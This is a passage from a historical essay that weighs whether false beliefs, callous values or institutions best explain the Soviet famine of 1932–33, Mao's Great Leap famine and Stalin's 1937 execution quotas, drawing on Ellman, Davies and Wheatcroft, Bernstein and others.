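Alexander Chayanov, one of the country's leading agricultural economists, was among those who had seen the danger. He had spent years studying peasant households, and he argued that size helps a farm much less than a factory, because a larger farm has to move workers, manure and hay farther, which costs more. He wanted peasants to cooperate where size did help, for instance in selling grain and processing milk, but to go on growing most crops and keeping animals as families. In December 1929 Stalin attacked his theories by name in a speech to Marxist specialists on agriculture. The following summer the police arrested Chayanov and accused him of leading a "Toiling Peasants' Party", which they had invented. He was in prison during the famine, and they shot him in 1937.

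Nikolai Bukharin is the better test of the belief account, because he shared Stalin's goal of a socialist industrial country and sat with him in the Politburo. When peasants held back grain in the winter of 1927–28, Stalin sent officials to seize it. Bukharin wanted to offer peasants better prices and more goods to buy, even if heavy industry grew more slowly. He warned that peasants would sow less if the state kept taking their grain. In July 1928 he privately told another Bolshevik, Lev Kamenev, that Stalin's policy would lead to uprisings and that Stalin would have to drown them in blood. Stalin had Bukharin removed from the Politburo in November 1929 and shot in 1938.

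His warning fits the belief account, since he argued that the policy would defeat its own purpose. But he also accused Stalin of the "military-feudal exploitation" of the peasantry, so the two men disagreed about how a socialist state may treat peasants as well as how much peasants would sow.

Bukharin's programme might not have worked. Davies and Wheatcroft doubt that the Soviet Union could have industrialised successfully under the market arrangements of the 1920s, given its circumstances at home and abroad. But they also think the investment plans of 1929–31 were impossibly high and wasted resources on projects that the government had to abandon. Stalin could therefore have rejected Bukharin's programme and still taken his warning about the peasants seriously.

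Stalin held to his mistaken view of farming after hearing a good argument against it, so his certainty is part of the explanation from the start. His treatment of the critics also made the mistake harder to correct. After Chayanov's arrest in 1930, agronomists who doubted the official forecasts knew they could be arrested for saying so.

### What the leaders were willing to accept

On 7 August 1932 the government introduced the death penalty for stealing collective-farm property, including grain from the fields. Stalin had proposed the decree and wanted execution to be the normal sentence. According to Ellman, the courts and the political police passed more than 200,000 sentences under it in 1932 and 1933. More than 11,000 seem to have been death sentences, and most of the others were for five to ten years in the camps. More people would have been executed if judges and police officers had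 not been reluctant to apply the decree. Ellman objects to calling the offence stealing, because the peasants had sown, weeded and harvested the grain they took to eat.

On 22 January 1933 Stalin and Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of the government, ordered the police to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine and the North Caucasus. They claimed in the directive that enemies of Soviet power had organised the exodus to turn people elsewhere against collective farms. By 20 March the police had picked up 225,000 people and sent 87 per cent of them home. Ellman estimates that the ban may have caused 150,000 deaths.

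The Soviet Union also kept exporting grain, sending 1.8 million tonnes abroad between July 1932 and June 1933. Ellman calculates that this would have fed more than five million people for a year. The leaders may still have hoped to find more grain in the villages when they exported some of this before the worst months, but they had less excuse for the later exports.

Stalin also declined to ask for foreign help, although Ukraine's president, Hryhorii Petrovsky, had proposed it in February 1932. Grain was cheap on the world market. Ellman estimates that purchases and charity could have brought in half a million tonnes and saved 1.5 million lives, a rough figure that assumes the grain would have reached the people who needed it. Davies and Wheatcroft explain that the government was desperately short of foreign currency, and that an appeal would have undermined its claims about the success of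 collectivisation. But the currency shortage explains only why Stalin did not buy grain, not why he did not ask for it as a gift.

Lenin had behaved differently. During the famine of 1921–22 his government admitted that people were starving, and foreign aid, much of it American, saved many lives. Ellman warns against concluding that Lenin was kinder, because he thinks both men judged a famine by whether it helped or harmed the revolution. Lenin had reasons to fight the famine in 1921, since he needed to revive the economy and wanted to win over workers in western Europe. In 1922–23 the government exported grain to raise money for industry while the American Relief Administration was still feeding Soviet citizens. Even so, Lenin's case shows that a committed Bolshevik could accept help. Stalin's government accepted it in the 1940s, so no fixed principle prevented him from doing so in 1932.

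In the spring of 1933 the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to Stalin that officials in his district on the Don were torturing peasants to make them give up grain, and that people were starving. Stalin believed enough of this to send grain and an official to investigate. But on 6 May he replied that Sholokhov had seen only one side of the matter. In a passage that Ellman quotes, Stalin accused the district's "esteemed grain growers" of staging a sit-down strike and of being quite willing to let soldiers and workers go hungry. He said they were waging a "quiet" war of starvation against Soviet power.

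Ellman interprets this as an "accusation in a mirror", a propaganda technique in which people accuse their enemies of what they themselves are doing. He points out that Stalin blamed the Nazis for the massacre of Polish prisoners at Katyn, which Stalin himself had authorised. Davies and Wheatcroft reply that Stalin was simply finding a scapegoat. Stalin wrote the letter when the famine was at its peak, and they argue that blaming someone afterwards shows only a wish to escape blame. He knew by then that the peasants were starving. Both sides accept that he thought they had brought the famine on themselves, and the letter is better evidence of that.

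Stanislav Kosior, the party leader in Ukraine, expressed the same attitude in a report to Stalin on 15 March 1933. He complained that poor preparation for sowing in the worst-hit districts showed that hunger had "not yet taught many collective farmers good sense". He did not mention that starving people are too weak to sow. Ellman concludes that the leaders saw hunger as a way to teach peasants to work. Davies and Wheatcroft point out that Kosior ended the same report with an urgent request for grain, and that the Politburo granted more three days later. Kosior would hardly have asked Stalin for grain if he knew Stalin wanted the peasants dead. Ellman answers that Kosior was trying to persuade Stalin, so his arguments are evidence of what he thought Stalin liked to hear. Both readings can be right, since Kosior may have wanted to save people and thought he was more likely to get grain if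 he blamed them first.

### Was there a plan to starve the peasants?

The best evidence against a plan is that the leaders repeatedly reduced their own demands. Davies and Wheatcroft give these figures for the 1932 harvest:

| Million tonnes of grain | First plan | Reduced to |
|---|---|---|
| State collections, whole country | 23.5 | 19.6 |
| Collections from peasant farms in Ukraine | 5.83 | 3.77 |
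| Collections in the North Caucasus | 2.52 | 1.59 |
| Exports | 6.2 | 1.8 |

The fall in exports was large even compared with the 4.8 million tonnes the Soviet Union had actually shipped the year before. The government also failed to build the reserve it wanted in case of war with Japan. As late as December 1932 it planned to have 3.7 million tonnes in store by the following July, but it ended up with 2 million at most, less than two months' supply. Many workers in the towns also received close to a starvation ration of bread, and in June and July 1933 urban death rates in Russia were about twice the normal level. These facts are hard to reconcile with the idea that Stalin had plenty of grain and created a shortage to punish the villages.

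Ellman replies that the leaders cut the plans because there was no more grain to collect. That may explain most of the reductions, but not why the Politburo sent food back to the countryside. Between February and July 1933 it issued 35 decisions to do so, mainly for Ukraine and the North Caucasus. These decisions were top secret, so Stalin cannot have made them for show.

The Soviet relief was small. Ellman compares it with the relief that the tsar's government and private charities organised in 1891–92, which began earlier in the year and provided more grain for a smaller population. That famine killed about 8 per cent as many people as the Soviet one. Ellman also says that the Soviet relief decisions are consistent with his view, because he claims only that Stalin wanted to kill some peasants, the "counter-revolutionaries" and "idlers". Stalin still needed peasants as soldiers and workers.

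Ellman bases this narrower claim partly on deportation plans. In early 1933 the leaders discussed deporting three million people, then two million. The police estimated that moving two million would cost 1.4 billion roubles. The Politburo approved one million in March and had cut the figure to about half that by the summer, while deaths in the villages were rising. Ellman suggests that starvation had become a cheaper way of getting rid of the same enemies. Davies and Wheatcroft think the plans failed because the receiving regions could not cope and because of disasters such as the one at Nazino, a Siberian island where the authorities left thousands of deportees with almost nothing to eat. Ellman has the stronger case on Nazino, since the report that made it notorious dates from August 1933, after the cuts. But the cost of deportation is enough to explain why the leaders abandoned it, and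 no record shows that any of them compared it with the cost of letting people starve.

Davies and Wheatcroft also ask how such a policy could have worked if nobody knew about it. Molotov and Kaganovich, in secret letters to Stalin, described deaths from hunger as an evil that officials should reduce as far as they could. In their reports, the police criticised local authorities for taking peasants' last food and called it a violation of the party line. Ellman answers that a missing order proves little, because nobody has found the 1937 decision to authorise torture either. This is true, but the police who carried out that decision knew they had permission. Ellman also concedes that Stalin may have intended only a very small proportion of the deaths.

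The historian Robert Conquest made the best-known case that the famine was deliberate in *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986). But in 2003 he wrote to Davies and Wheatcroft that he did not think Stalin had purposely inflicted it. He thought Stalin could have prevented the famine once it was imminent, but put other Soviet interests ahead of feeding the starving, "thus consciously abetting it". Davies and Wheatcroft replied in print that this was close to their own position.

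Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "intention". Davies and Wheatcroft use it to mean that Stalin wanted people to die. Ellman prefers a test that British judges set out for murder cases in 1985, under which a jury may infer intent if death was a natural consequence of the act and the defendant foresaw it. Turning back starving peasants meets that test, unless Stalin did not understand what would happen to them. But the test does not distinguish low regard for the victims from a wish to kill them, and the evidence for low regard is far stronger.

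### Why so many of the dead were Ukrainian

If Stalin simply cared too little about peasants in general, being Ukrainian should not have affected a peasant's chance of dying in the famine. Economists have tested this prediction with data on mortality, weather and harvests.

Naumenko (2021), in *The Political Economy of Famine*, compared districts within Ukraine. She found that the weather in 1931 and 1932 should have produced harvests close to the late-1920s average. Weather explains at most 8.1 per cent of the excess deaths, while collectivisation explains up to 52 per cent. She also found some evidence of discrimination against ethnic Ukrainians and Germans. But she and her co-authors later acknowledged that the study could not separate famine deaths from ordinary ones and had no data on how much grain the state took from each place.

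Markevich and colleagues studied 19 provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus between the wars, and first asked whether Ukraine had enough food. They estimate that procurement left its rural population with about half a kilogram of grain per person per day after the 1932 harvest, when people needed 0.78. If Ukraine had fed its own towns and sent no grain away, everyone there would have had 0.79. The other Soviet republics could have managed without Ukrainian grain, since they had grown about a kilogram per person per day. Ukraine's margin is thin, especially since these amounts include seed for the next crop and ignore storage losses. But 0.78 kilograms is enough for heavy work, and people can survive on less.

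They then compared deaths in provinces with different shares of ethnic Ukrainians in the 1926 census. They allowed for harvests, the size of the towns, each province's usual death rate and changes that affected the whole country. During the famine, a province inhabited entirely by Ukrainians would have had 51 more deaths per 1,000 people than one with no Ukrainians and the same harvest. The size of the harvest made no clear difference. The pattern also appears among Ukrainians in Russia and Belarus, and between districts of the same province. It does not appear in the famine of 1892, so a lasting feature of Ukrainian farming or society is unlikely to explain it.

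These results imply that deaths from the famine would have been 77 per cent lower across the three republics, and 92 per cent lower in Ukraine, if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else. These figures cover everything that made the famine worse for Ukrainians, whatever the reason, so they do not measure the share of deaths that anyone intended. Grain collection accounts for roughly half of the effect. For the same harvest, the state took a share 18 percentage points larger from an entirely Ukrainian province than from one without Ukrainians.

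Mark Tauger, a historian of Soviet agriculture, rejects much of this work. He criticises Naumenko for using unreliable official figures and for ignoring crop diseases and pests, which can spread in weather that is otherwise good for grain. He argues that heavy procurement cannot explain the famine because the government sharply reduced it in 1932. He adds that if collectivisation had caused the famine, more famines should have followed as it spread, but the 1933 harvest was much better.

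Tauger is probably right that weather records alone miss much of what went wrong with the crop. But a natural disaster could explain the pattern in the joint study only if it hit Ukrainians especially hard in several parts of the country. The cut in procurement is also a weaker answer than it seems. Markevich and colleagues estimate that the state took 43 per cent of Ukraine's grain in 1931 and 46 per cent in 1932, so procurement fell only about as fast as the harvest. And the upheaval of the first years of collective farming could have caused one famine without making another inevitable.

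It is less clear why the state took more from Ukrainians. Ukrainian provinces seem to have resisted collectivisation more strongly. In August 1932 Stalin wrote to Kaganovich that "we may lose Ukraine", and according to Nikita Khrushchev's memoirs, Kaganovich liked to say that every Ukrainian was potentially a nationalist. A leader with these fears might have punished Ukrainians on purpose. He might also have sincerely thought they were hiding more grain than other peasants, in which case part of the bias came from a false belief about them. An earlier version of the study, *The political economic causes of the Soviet Great Famine, 1932–33*, described the evidence as consistent with an effort to control grain production and not with an intent to exterminate.

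The bias was already present in 1928, when the first Five-Year Plan set procurement targets that would have left Ukrainian areas with less grain than other areas with the same production target. But nobody would have starved if harvests had been as large as the planners expected. Markevich and colleagues therefore leave open when the leaders decided to let Ukrainians die. They think it may have been only in 1932, when the harvest failed and the leaders had to choose between collecting grain and saving lives.

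### The correction test in 1931 and in 1933

Even with the same values, Stalin would have had strong reasons to slow collectivisation if he had known in the spring of 1931 that the harvest would fail, that the horses would die before tractors could replace them and that most peasants hated the collective farms. He wanted grain for the towns, for export and for the army, and collectivisation was about to greatly reduce the supply. The leadership's response in May 1932 supports this. When the leaders could no longer overlook the crisis, they lowered the grain targets and made it legal for collective farmers to sell food at markets.

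Better values alone would have helped less with grain procurement, because a kind leader who expected a record harvest could have demanded millions of tonnes in good conscience. He would not have deported 1.8 million people, though, and without that much force fewer peasants might have slaughtered their animals. False belief was the main fault in 1931, although Stalin had been too certain of his beliefs to heed Bukharin and Chayanov, and his low regard for peasants made the methods worse.

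By February 1933 Stalin had much better information. He had approved relief for starving districts, so he knew that people there were dying. He still wrongly believed in sabotage and probably in hidden grain. An accurate count of the grain in the villages might have stopped some of the searches, and perhaps Kaganovich's seizure of the seed in December. But it would have given Stalin no new reason to stop exports, let peasants leave or ask for foreign food, because he already knew about the hunger and had decided against all three.

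If Stalin had kept his false beliefs but been unwilling to let people starve, even people he considered saboteurs, he would have had to do all three. Leaving more grain in the villages was a harder choice, because the towns were hungry too and some of the deaths would have shifted to them. Foreign aid would have fed people without that trade-off and with little harm to industry, and Stalin went without it largely to protect the reputation of his policy. His values were therefore the main fault in the winter of 1932–33, though perhaps not yet in December, when he may have believed that reports of famine were made up.

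Sholokhov's letters came close to testing whether Stalin would change course when told about the famine. Sholokhov, a writer Stalin respected, described the starvation in detail, and Stalin sent grain. But Stalin had already been getting reports of hunger from many other districts for months. Even after the letters, he kept the ban on leaving Ukraine and the North Caucasus and did not ask for help from abroad.

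## China's famine of 1959–61: what Mao knew and when

Mao expressed concern about deaths from hunger as early as October 1958, nine months after he launched the Great Leap Forward. That winter he condemned some of its worst abuses, and in the spring he told officials to set realistic targets. But in the summer of 1959 he revived the policies he had just criticised, and most of the victims died after that. He retreated again at the end of 1960. Because he changed course three times, we can ask what he had learned before each change.

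### The farming methods of 1958

In a July 1955 speech, Mao argued that China could not industrialise unless farming made a leap from small plots and draught animals to large mechanised farms. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang 2001) explains why this seemed plausible to him. Farm output had grown between 1953 and 1957 while peasants were joining collectives, so collectivisation appeared to be working. But the communes of 1958 had very few machines, so the leap in yields had to come from hard labour and new techniques.

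One technique was close planting, or setting seedlings far more densely than usual. It owed much to Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics and had enjoyed Stalin's support. Plants of the same species compete intensely because they need the same light, water and nutrients, but Lysenko taught that they do not compete. Slightly denser planting can raise yields where farmers have sown too thinly, but in a very crowded field many seedlings die, the survivors produce small ears, and disease spreads easily through the damp, still air between the stalks.

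Deep ploughing also took a sensible idea much too far. Loosening the soil helps roots grow, but most of the nutrients lie near the surface, and digging deep buries them under poor subsoil. In a rice paddy, deep digging can also break the hard layer that stops water from draining. Soviet farms tried the method first, and according to Bianco's *Comparing the Soviet and Chinese Famines* (2016), Mao meant to outdo them. Peasants often dug down a metre, and sometimes four or five. In Guizhou, some trenches were so deep that the diggers roped themselves together to avoid drowning. In Anhui, some fields produced nothing for several years afterwards.

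Bramall (2011), in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, describes a less famous mistake. Sichuan's farmers traditionally kept many paddies flooded through the winter to store water in case the spring was dry. The provincial government drained these fields to grow more winter wheat before it had finished the irrigation works meant to replace them. About 70 per cent of the paddies in Fuling district had been of this kind, and in July and August 1959 the district had less than half its normal rain. Bramall estimates that drought alone cut Fuling's grain output by 14 per cent compared with 1957, out of a total fall of 24 per cent. The party's own policy had left Fuling's farmers with much less protection against drought, though the party later blamed the weather for the famine. Across Sichuan, drought explains about a fifth of the fall in output in 1959 and about a tenth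 in each of the next two years.

The new irrigation works were often poorly built. ChinaFile's *The Worst Man-Made Catastrophe, Ever* cites an official report that 235 dams and reservoirs collapsed in 1960 because of faulty construction.

A few trial plots would have exposed the faults of close planting and deep ploughing within a season or two. But according to *Plant less, produce more, harvest less*, an article in the London Review of Books, Mao assumed that a "proletarian science" could defeat "bourgeois science", much as one side defeats another in politics. Kang Sheng, one of his lieutenants, declared in 1958 that science "is simply acting daringly". Someone who believes that has little reason to wait for trial results, and may well mistake an agronomist's doubts for cowardice.

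### The imaginary harvest

The provinces reported a grain harvest of 450 million tonnes for 1958, compared with 195 million the year before. Mao reduced this to 375 million, which became the official figure. Bianco puts the real harvest at 197.6 million. So Mao knew that officials were exaggerating, but not by how much. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) argue that local officials competed to report the highest yields because they knew what Mao hoped to hear. Some scientists also encouraged him, including the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen, who published an article arguing that enormous yields were theoretically possible.

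The leaders began to discuss what to do with the surplus grain. Mao suggested that peasants work only in the mornings and spend the afternoons cultivating their minds. He set a target of 525 million tonnes for 1959 and, thinking that China needed less farmland, reduced the cultivated area by a tenth. These decisions are strong evidence that he was sincere. If he had known the true figure and wanted grain for factories and exports, he would not have cut farmland during a shortage.

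The government also moved workers out of farming. An and colleagues report that the government recruited 16.4 million peasants to the cities in 1958, about twice the industrial workforce of the previous year. Others stayed in the countryside but stopped farming. One Sichuan county sent 30,000 farmers about 80 kilometres away to make iron and steel. About a tenth of the province's supposed harvest reportedly rotted in the fields because too few people were left to gather it.

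### Why grain output fell

China's grain output fell by 15 per cent in 1959 and by another 16 per cent in 1960. Li and Yang (2005), in *The Great Leap Forward*, attribute 61 per cent of the decline to two policies: diverting labour and other resources to industry, and procuring too much grain. Procurement reduced the next harvest as well as the food supply, because hungry peasants could not work as hard.

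Li and Yang had developed their method with Mark Yuying An in the 2001 paper. They collected data from the provinces, partly by surveying local archives and agricultural experts, and estimated how strongly grain output depended on such things as labour, land, weather and the amount of food left for the people doing the work. They then multiplied the change in each factor by its estimated effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a 10 per cent cut in labour reduces output by 5 per cent. If labour falls by 10 per cent and output falls by 25 per cent, the loss of labour accounts for a fifth of the decline. The 2001 paper gives these shares:

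| Factor | Share of the fall in output |
|---|---|
| Excessive procurement, which left peasants too weak to work well | 51.7% |
| Diversion of labour and other resources to industry | 28.6% |
| Communal canteens | 17.5% |
| Bad weather | 16.2% |
| Greater use of modern inputs, which raised output | −15.8% |

In this version the first two factors together account for about 80 per cent of the decline, against 61 per cent in the published article, so each factor's share is only a rough estimate. The list has no separate entry for close planting or deep ploughing, and nobody knows how much those methods reduced the harvest. They may have mattered less than the imaginary harvest credited to them, which made it seem safe to take more grain and send more farmers away.

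An and colleagues assume a planner who wrongly expects collective farms to be far more productive, which is a factual belief, and who is impatient to industrialise, which is a value. A more patient planner with the same belief could have waited for a second good harvest before moving millions of people.

### Hunger and hidden grain

Beijing had information about hunger early on. On 25 April 1958, according to Bernstein's review of Zhou Xun's documents, the Central Committee's office circulated a summary of telephone reports of severe food shortages in sixteen provinces and regions. In Anhui 1.3 million people had no food, and in one county of Gansu 795 people had died. Food often ran short in spring, before the new harvest, but these shortages were much worse than usual. The summary blamed local officials for failing to uncover the problem.

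In October 1958 Mao learned that 40,000 people had starved to death in Yunnan, and expressed real concern. Bernstein's article *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006) shows that by late autumn he was condemning officials who worked peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest. He recognised that a major cause was officials' fear of seeming "rightist" if they put people's welfare before production. He demanded that they correct these abuses, but would not accept that this required abandoning the Leap.

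Meanwhile the state was struggling to collect its grain, and Mao blamed the peasants. In February 1959 he told a meeting at Zhengzhou that peasants almost everywhere were "concealing production and dividing it among themselves". The speech, in the *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, also refers to the bumper harvest of 1958. If that harvest had been real, his conclusion would have been reasonable, since the missing grain had to be somewhere. Peasants did hide some grain, as they had in earlier years, which made his explanation more convincing.

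The party had also taught officials to distrust complaints of hunger. *China's Great Leap Famine* (Schmalzer, 2019) cites an August 1957 article in the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, about a county where 90 per cent of collective farm members said they were short of grain. After "education and discussion", only 10 per cent still said so. The newspaper took this as proof that the shortage had mostly been in the peasants' minds, and an official who accepted that reasoning could not learn about a famine by asking starving peasants.

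On 25 March 1959, at a party conference in Shanghai, Mao commented on a report about grain procurement. He called the shortfalls terrible in some respects and demanded a relentless effort to collect more. As long as the state took no more than a third of the crop, he said, "peasants will not rebel". He based this limit on the risk of revolt rather than on how much people needed to eat. Bernstein points out that the limit is ambiguous, because Mao did not say whether it applied to all the grain the state collected or only to what it kept after selling some back to villages that needed it.

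Yet a few weeks later Mao was worrying about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation, and he had the figures flown to the party secretaries of the affected provinces so that they would deal with the emergency. On 29 April, in a letter published as *Intra Party Correspondence*, he told officials at every level down to the village production team to base their targets on what was possible and to ignore impossible instructions from above. *Stalin's and Mao's Famines* compares Mao's retreat with Stalin's in 1930, which also came a few months after the start of a great campaign and ended with a new assault on the countryside.

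Mao could have been sincere both in pressing for more grain deliveries and in ordering relief in the same spring, if he thought that China had plenty of grain and that some villages were hiding it while others went hungry through mismanagement.

### "Half the people"

In the most notorious remark of the famine, Mao told the same Shanghai conference that people starve when food is short, and that it was "better to let half the people die" so that the rest could eat properly.

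In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, Dikötter (2010) quotes this remark as evidence that Mao knew about the deaths and was indifferent to them. Zhou Xun, who published the document in English, also blames Mao personally for the famine. *A calamity made by man*, the South China Morning Post's review of her collection, treats the remark as "proof irrefutable" that he condoned mass starvation.

Bernstein thinks it was hyperbole. Mao liked shocking statements, and he spoke just as casually about half of humanity dying in a nuclear war. His alarm over the deaths in Yunnan and over the 25.2 million people short of food shows that he did not accept mass death at the time.

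In the longer passage that Schmalzer quotes, Mao was discussing what industry should achieve in the next three months, and he warned that sharing resources evenly would ruin the Great Leap. The People's Daily had made the same argument the previous November, saying that China should use its scarce steel to build a rolling mill instead of giving everyone a little, as a family might hatch its eggs instead of eating them. Anthony Garnaut, whom Schmalzer quotes, concludes that the "people" Mao was willing to let die were large industrial projects. Garnaut also found a phrase missing from Zhou's version that makes the industrial context clearer. The journalist Yang Jisheng, who wrote a major history of the famine, disputes that Mao made the remark at all.

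The industrial reading fits the surrounding sentences best, so the remark is poor evidence that Mao planned or accepted a famine. But the state also allocated food by the principle he was defending, giving scarce resources to the most important users. People outside the conference took his words literally. Soon afterwards a poster appeared in Shandong claiming that Chairman Mao had ordered half the population to starve. In Sichuan, a former secretary of a commune where 14.5 per cent of the members had died said "a few dead is nothing", arguing that 30 per cent of the Soviet people had died to build socialism.

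### Lushan

In July 1959 the party leaders met at Lushan, at first to correct the Leap's mistakes. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a private letter. He praised the Leap's achievements but criticised the exaggerated reports and the waste, which he blamed on "petit-bourgeois fanaticism". Ó Gráda points out that Peng was complaining more about the follies of the Leap's first phase than about famine. Much of what he wrote resembled what Mao had been saying since the previous autumn.

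Mao circulated the letter and answered it in his *Speech At The Lushan Conference* on 23 July. He said he had taken sleeping pills three times and still could not sleep, and he advised comrades who disliked hearing bad things about themselves to listen. He then had the conference condemn Peng as the leader of an anti-party group. According to Bianco, the other leaders had not disagreed with Peng before Mao's outburst, but they now criticised him all the more readily. In a later speech, also in the *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, Mao mocked people who seized on every shortage of pork, soap, umbrellas or women's hair-grips to say the party had done badly.

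After Lushan, Mao launched a new and much harsher campaign against "rightists" and revived the Leap, and he kept this up into the spring of 1960. Bernstein calls this "wilfulness". He argues that by the end of 1958 Mao had recognised both the starvation and the fear that drove officials to extremes, so he should have known that frightening them even more and bringing back the same radical policies would have results at least as bad. Bernstein concludes that Mao deliberately ignored what he had learned for the sake of his ideological and economic goals.

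The weak point in this argument is the difference between what Mao knew and what he should have known. He may have thought his spring corrections had solved the worst problems. He also suspected Peng of plotting against him with Soviet support, so he may have seen the letter as a bid for power and hardly considered whether it was true. But even if Peng was plotting, Mao had no reason to forget the deaths in Yunnan. He could have dismissed Peng and kept the more moderate policies.

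In the procurement season that followed, the state took 39.7 per cent of the grain crop. It later sold some back to the countryside but kept 28 per cent, still a record share. Bianco puts the total taken at 67.4 million tonnes, which would have been only 13 per cent of the original 1959 harvest target of 525 million. But in August 1959 the leaders had cut that target to 275 million tonnes and the official figure for the 1958 harvest from 375 to 250 million. They had just admitted a huge error in their statistics, yet they set procurement as if the new figures were sound.

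In Guangshan County, Henan, the grain quota for 1959 was 31.5 per cent of the harvest that officials declared, which was within Mao's limit of a third, but more than 85 per cent of the real harvest. Officials collected about 70 per cent, then launched a brutal search for the grain they thought was missing.

Bianco quotes estimates of 0.9 million deaths from hunger in 1958, 4.8 million in 1959, 17 million in 1960, 8.5 million in 1961 and 3.4 million in 1962. He thinks most of the 1959 deaths came in the last four months, and that Mao's reaction to Peng may have tripled the total.

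### What Mao knew in 1960

Historians disagree most about the year after Lushan. Dikötter says Mao received many reports of what was happening, some of them handwritten, and pushed for even more grain. According to ChinaFile, Yang Jisheng mainly argues that the party knew exactly what was going on, from the village chief up to Mao.

Ó Gráda thinks the leaders were slow to understand the scale of the disaster. Mao's doctor doubted that Mao really knew, and China had no secret police as well informed as the Soviet one. Fan and colleagues find that false harvest figures kept the central government for two years from recognising a widespread famine or organising systematic relief. Ó Gráda describes Mao's fault as "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance", which he distinguishes from knowingly starving millions.

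Bernstein takes a position between these views. He writes in his review that Mao essentially forgot about starvation after the summer of 1959. In his earlier article, he notes that in the spring of 1960 Mao again expressed concern about abnormal deaths but did not apply the pressure needed to stop them. If so, Mao knew for at least six months before his final retreat that people were dying in unusual numbers, though probably not how many.

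The state's other decisions are easier to establish, and they favoured the cities. People needed roughly 200 kilograms of grain each, but in 1959 Sichuan's countryside had about 133 per person, while its towns had 350. That year 49 per 1,000 people died in the countryside and 21 per 1,000 in the towns. Sichuan was still sending grain to other provinces and to the Soviet Union. Bianco cites an estimate that the grain China exported in 1960 could have saved more than five million lives. State granaries in Henan and Anhui held over two million tonnes that year, enough to prevent the deaths in the worst-hit prefecture on the border between them.

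### Xinyang and the retreat

In October 1960 Mao received a report that 1.05 million people had died from hunger and violence in Xinyang prefecture, about 14 per cent of its population. The report deeply shocked him. He blamed class enemies among the lower officials, but also began to change policy. The government sent a million workers in Gansu back from industry to farming, and made concessions to peasants elsewhere. In January 1961 Mao told the Central Committee that building socialism should take half a century. China, which had exported a net 2.7 million tonnes of grain in 1958, imported 4.5 million in 1961.

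Liu Shaoqi, China's president, learned how bad things were when he visited his home village in Hunan in the spring of 1961. Peasants there told him that the disaster was three parts natural and seven parts man-made. The official explanation reversed those proportions. Liu had supported the Great Leap Forward, but he accepted the peasants' judgment and repeated it to his colleagues. The chief planner, Li Fuchun, also admitted that policies he had promoted had caused deaths, and described the Leap as "too high, too big, too equal, too dispersed, too chaotic, too fast".

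Most of the party did not go so far. In January 1962 it held a conference of seven thousand officials to agree on what had gone wrong. Garnaut (2014), in *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine*, says the prevailing view there was that natural disasters were mainly to blame, and that some people had died of malnutrition in isolated districts. Liu told the conference that many of the points in Peng's letter had been true, but that Peng had still deserved condemnation for forming a faction with foreign connections. Peng was not restored to office, and Liu later died in custody after Mao turned on him in the Cultural Revolution.

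Mao also limited the retreat from the Great Leap Forward. Zeng Xisheng, the party leader in Anhui, had been one of the Leap's most radical supporters, and more than six million people died in his province. He came to regret his support and allowed peasant households to farm land under contract. Mao considered this a dangerous step to the right, and in 1962 the party labelled Zeng a rightist for it.

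### The correction test before and after Lushan

True beliefs would have made a great difference in 1958, even if Mao's values had stayed the same. If Mao had known that the harvest was under 200 million tonnes, he would have had no reason to cut the farmland or to keep millions of farmers making steel at harvest time, because industry also depended on the grain. Better values alone would have helped less. A kind leader who believed the harvest was 375 million tonnes might also have told peasants to eat their fill and rest in the afternoon. But he would probably not have punished so many critics in 1957, and might then have received more honest figures.

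The test gives a different result for the months after Lushan. Mao still had false beliefs about the harvest and about hidden grain, and an accurate report might have stopped him sooner. The best evidence for this is that the Xinyang report did change his policy. But by July 1959 he already knew that people had starved, that the statistics were badly wrong and that frightened officials lied. If he had held the same false beliefs but been unwilling to risk another famine, he would have checked the new harvest figures before taking more grain and let officials report hunger without fear. He could have done both, and together they would probably have saved most of the people who died in 1960.

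A false belief was the main fault in 1958, and Mao's certainty and low regard for the peasants were the main faults after Lushan. His certainty is easier to document than his low regard for the peasants, because we have his attack on Peng and his ridicule of people who complained about shortages, but no clear statement from him that the Leap was worth millions of lives.

### What each account has to explain

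Defenders of the belief account can point to the reduced farmland, the quotas based on imaginary harvests and the retreat after Xinyang. The revival of the Leap in 1959 is hardest for them to explain, because Mao had already received much of the information that should have corrected his beliefs. They can reply that Mao did not understand how large the danger was, but he had made it much harder for anyone to tell him.

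The value account better explains the revival, the exports and the priority given to the cities. Its defenders have to explain why Mao worried about 25.2 million hungry people in the spring of 1959, and why he gave up the Leap in 1960 when the deaths became undeniable. A leader willing to accept any number of deaths would have continued. Possibly the Leap was ruining industry as well as the countryside by 1960, so that even a leader who cared only about factories had to stop. This is plausible, but it does not explain why a report from one prefecture shocked him so much.

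The institutional account applies to both years, since Mao's power let him silence Peng and the officials below him had reasons to lie. It also helps to explain the contrasts between provinces, which appeared between neighbouring counties too. In 1960 the death rate was 175 per 1,000 in Sichuan's Pi County, whose officials had become more radical after Mao visited in March 1958, but it never exceeded 37 in nearby Shuangliu. Bramall attributes such contrasts largely to how local officials responded to orders from above. The institutional account has most difficulty explaining why Mao told officials to ignore unrealistic targets in April 1959 but was punishing them for doubting the Leap in August, since the institutions were much the same in both months.

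## Executions of supposed enemies in the Soviet Union and Cambodia

Stalin and Mao could believe for a time that nobody would starve when they took too much grain, but a leader who signs an execution order knows that people will die, and often how many. If false beliefs explain his decision, they must be beliefs about who the victims are and what they would do if they lived. Stalin and Pol Pot claimed to be destroying conspiracies, almost all of them imaginary. They may have believed these claims or merely found them useful.

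### Order 00447

On 2 July 1937 the Politburo told regional party and police chiefs to register every former kulak and criminal who had come home from exile or prison. They had five days to report how many of these people they would shoot and how many they would imprison. *The Great Terror*, a chapter of Jansen and Petrov's (2002) biography of Yezhov, gives some of the replies. Sergei Mironov, the police chief of Western Siberia, listed 10,924 people for execution. Nikita Khrushchev, who then ran the party in Moscow, listed 8,500 for execution and 32,805 for imprisonment.

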